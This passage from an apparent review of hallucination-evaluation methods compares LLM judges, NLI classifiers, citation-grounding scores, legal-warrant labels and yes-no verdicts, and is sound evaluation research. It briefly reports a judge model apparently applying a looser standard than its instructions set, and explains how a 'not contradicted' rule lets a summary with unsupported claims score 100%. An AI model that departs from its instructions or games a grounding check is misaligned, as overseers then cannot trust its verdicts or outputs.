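Seven judge models then labelled the same answers. One prompt instructed them to flag any claim that the reference did not support and not to use outside knowledge. Another instructed them to count only contradictions and false details as hallucinations, not details that were merely absent from the reference. The table gives the range of each judge's agreement with the human labels (kappa) across the three sets of answers.

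| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4 improved the most. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 144 of one model's 147 answers that the annotator had found correct. Its instructions were to flag everything the reference did not support, so these flags were not really mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the same 147 with the same prompt, so it probably applied a looser standard than the one it was given. Claude's high kappa here is therefore not evidence that it would judge faithfulness well.

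An NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters did worse than nearly all the judges, with a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05. In at least 98% of its errors, it flagged a correct answer. It can only test whether the reference entails the answer, and prompting can't change that criterion.

The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and ran all four with GPT-5 mini. Over the 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts reached a kappa of 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured), and the correctness prompts reached 0.71 and 0.74. The criterion mattered more than the format. But the correctness prompts both excused details absent from the source and let the judge use its own knowledge to spot false ones, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two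 changes.

A further test checked whether additions caused the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol took 140 answers that both annotators had found correct and deleted everything except the words that answered the question, without rewriting anything. Two deletions went wrong, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. GPT-5 mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions therefore caused more than half of its false alarms, though it still flagged 32 of the 138 shortened answers.

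These figures all measure agreement about factual correctness, and nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness. A "false positive" here is an answer that a person found true, whether or not the reference entailed it. A length limit cut off more than a quarter of the answers mid-sentence, and agreement with the annotator was lower for most label sources on those answers.

The study therefore gives no reason to excuse claims in a summary that are absent from its source, and Valjakka and colleagues don't suggest that it does. A quiz reference is a marking key, which nobody expects to contain everything true about Paris, whereas a summary is supposed to report the content of its source.

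### Choosing a rule for the purpose

For summaries, the best default is to count only what the source entails as grounded. A reader who finds claim 6 in a summary of the asthma report will assume that the report describes a tablet. The "not contradicted" rule would also be easy to exploit. A summary could state that the drug's maker funded the trial, that most patients were women and that the hospital plans a second study, and still score 100% if the source mentioned none of these things.

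The one exception worth considering is common knowledge, such as claim 3, in summaries of news.

Answers with citations need a narrower test, because readers expect to find each claim in the document cited for it. If the claim appears only in a retrieved document that the answer doesn't cite, the citation is wrong even though the claim is grounded in the collection. The score in *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a claim credit only if a suitable document supports it and the answer cites that document.

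Mishra and colleagues count documents labelled "partially supports" as suitable. This looks like the lenient rule that Lin and colleagues use, but the label describes how much of the user's question a document answers. Suppose the user asks who took part in the asthma trial and what it found, and one retrieved page gives the enrolment while another gives the 18% difference. Each page answers only part of the question, yet each can fully support a claim. Mishra and colleagues chose the broad label because classifying documents only as useful or useless leads systems to refuse whenever no single document fully answers the question.

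A supported claim without a citation gets no credit under this score, which may help explain some very low results. With a prompt of only 40 words, four models without special training scored at most 0.11, while versions trained to judge each document before answering scored 0.86 to 0.88. Some of that difference may come from learning to cite rather than from learning to stay within the evidence.

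When a user asks an open question without supplying a text, they want a true answer, so factual correctness is the natural thing to check. A retrieved page is only evidence. If it does not mention whether the drug is a tablet, it makes sense to search again before judging claim 6. Failing the claim immediately would penalise the model for what the first search missed, and passing it would accept an unchecked statement.

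### Law, where textual support is not enough

In law, a source can entail a claim without justifying reliance on it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, therefore replace the two-way relation between source and claim with a three-way relation, W(c, a, k), between a claim c, the legal authority a offered for it, and the context k, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case. The claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it.

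In the main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model answers yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and relevant, and it entails that ordinary civil appeals are due within 30 days. But the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who reads the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

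A claim can also lose its support over time. A summary of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* can accurately describe the decision's test for abortion restrictions, but the Supreme Court has since overruled the decision. Comparing the summary with the text of *Casey* won't reveal this, because the overruling is in a different document. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of legal claims, has an "Overruled" label for such cases, in addition to "Supported" and "Refuted".

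Taranukhin and Shwartz use seven support labels. Five of them (direct support, inferential support, partial support, contradiction and "no address") correspond roughly to the relations in a general grounding check. The other two are "out of scope", which covers authority that does not apply, such as a Californian trial order in a Canadian housing dispute, and "unsettled", which covers questions where valid sources conflict or none is decisive.

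Their rule for partial support is stricter and more useful than giving half credit. A partially supported claim counts only if the answer narrows it to what the authority supports. For example, "The ordinary deadline is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party" would earn credit, but an unqualified "30 days" would not. The same rule would suit claim 4, which would count only if the writer restored "may".

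They also weight errors by the harm they could do:

Weighted error = (sum of w(c) over the failed claims) / (sum of w(c) over all claims)

Suppose an answer contains three correct background statements, each with a weight of 1, and one wrong deadline with a weight of 5. The unweighted error rate is 25%, and the weighted rate is 5/8, or 63%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want designers to set them in advance and report how much the results change under other weights.

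Refusing to answer does not solve the problem, because their scheme scores the response separately from its claims. A response that refuses everything loses credit if a narrower answer was available, such as one telling the user in the example about the 60 days, which the user needed to know.

The evidence for the scheme is limited so far. The pilot used six prompts with three handwritten answers each, which produced 42 pairs of claim and authority. It shows that someone can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail or whether two lawyers would agree on the labels. The scheme would also take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time for 250 prompts. That time seems justified for deadlines and eligibility rules, because a purely textual check can approve the answers that cause harm.

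Good test material is also scarce. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests whether a court decision supports a lawyer's short description of it, and labels the description "neutral" when the decision doesn't contain enough information to tell. Lawyers overwhelmingly cite decisions that support their claims, so a checker that approved everything would do well on ordinary briefs. The benchmark therefore adds refuted and neutral claims made by altering supported ones.

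### The case for a yes-no verdict

Many checks have to end in a yes or a no, because a filter either shows a sentence or removes it. Separating "absent" from "contradicted" adds unnecessary work if nobody will act on the difference. People also disagree most about the middle labels, and judge models classify them poorly. When Tamber and colleagues had FaithJudge choose among consistent, benign and unwanted, it correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries. They now use it only for yes-no verdicts.

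Yes-no checks can also be very cheap. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts and write no text. One of these models, Perplexity Decider, matched the general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy of 82.7% on 2,675 human-labeled answers, summaries and business descriptions. Checking the whole set cost 9 cents with Perplexity Decider and about 11 dollars with GPT-6 Sol.

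Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol are equally accurate but tend to make opposite errors. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the texts with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of those without, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. The annotators found 65% of the texts free of hallucinations. At these error rates, Perplexity Decider would classify 74% of the texts as free of hallucinations, and GPT-6 Sol 48%.

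This test used the single label "hallucinated" for both contradicted and unsupported content, so it is unclear from the verdicts alone whether GPT-6 Sol's extra flags marked harmless additions or misreadings. The low cost does not depend on having only two verdicts. These models choose from whatever list they receive, so a team could offer them three or four, although Liu and colleagues tested only two.

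Some systems ask the judge to distinguish several relations but record only a binary verdict. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) prompts a model to analyse whether a cited document supports a legal claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and then to conclude yes or no. One more output field would have recorded which relation the model found. Without it, anyone who later wants to count the contradictory citations has to extract them from the written explanations.

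A team can collect finer labels and merge them afterwards, which is the best reply to the case for yes-no verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does this with its four verdicts, changing "conflicting evidence" to "not enough information" for datasets that have only three verdicts.

Merging labels is less useful if asking for more of them makes the final yes or no less accurate. FaithJudge's published results allow a rough test, because the same judge labelled the same summaries both ways. When asked for a yes or no, it had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the unwanted and consistent summaries. When asked for three labels, its balanced accuracy would have been 83.5% with benign merged into unwanted, or 82.2% with benign merged into consistent. This is one judge on one dataset, but the loss is small, even though the benign label itself was nearly useless.

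A team that keeps the labels can compute six different scores from them and may be tempted to publish whichever looks best. It should therefore choose the counting rule before it sees the results, and publish the count for each label next to the score.
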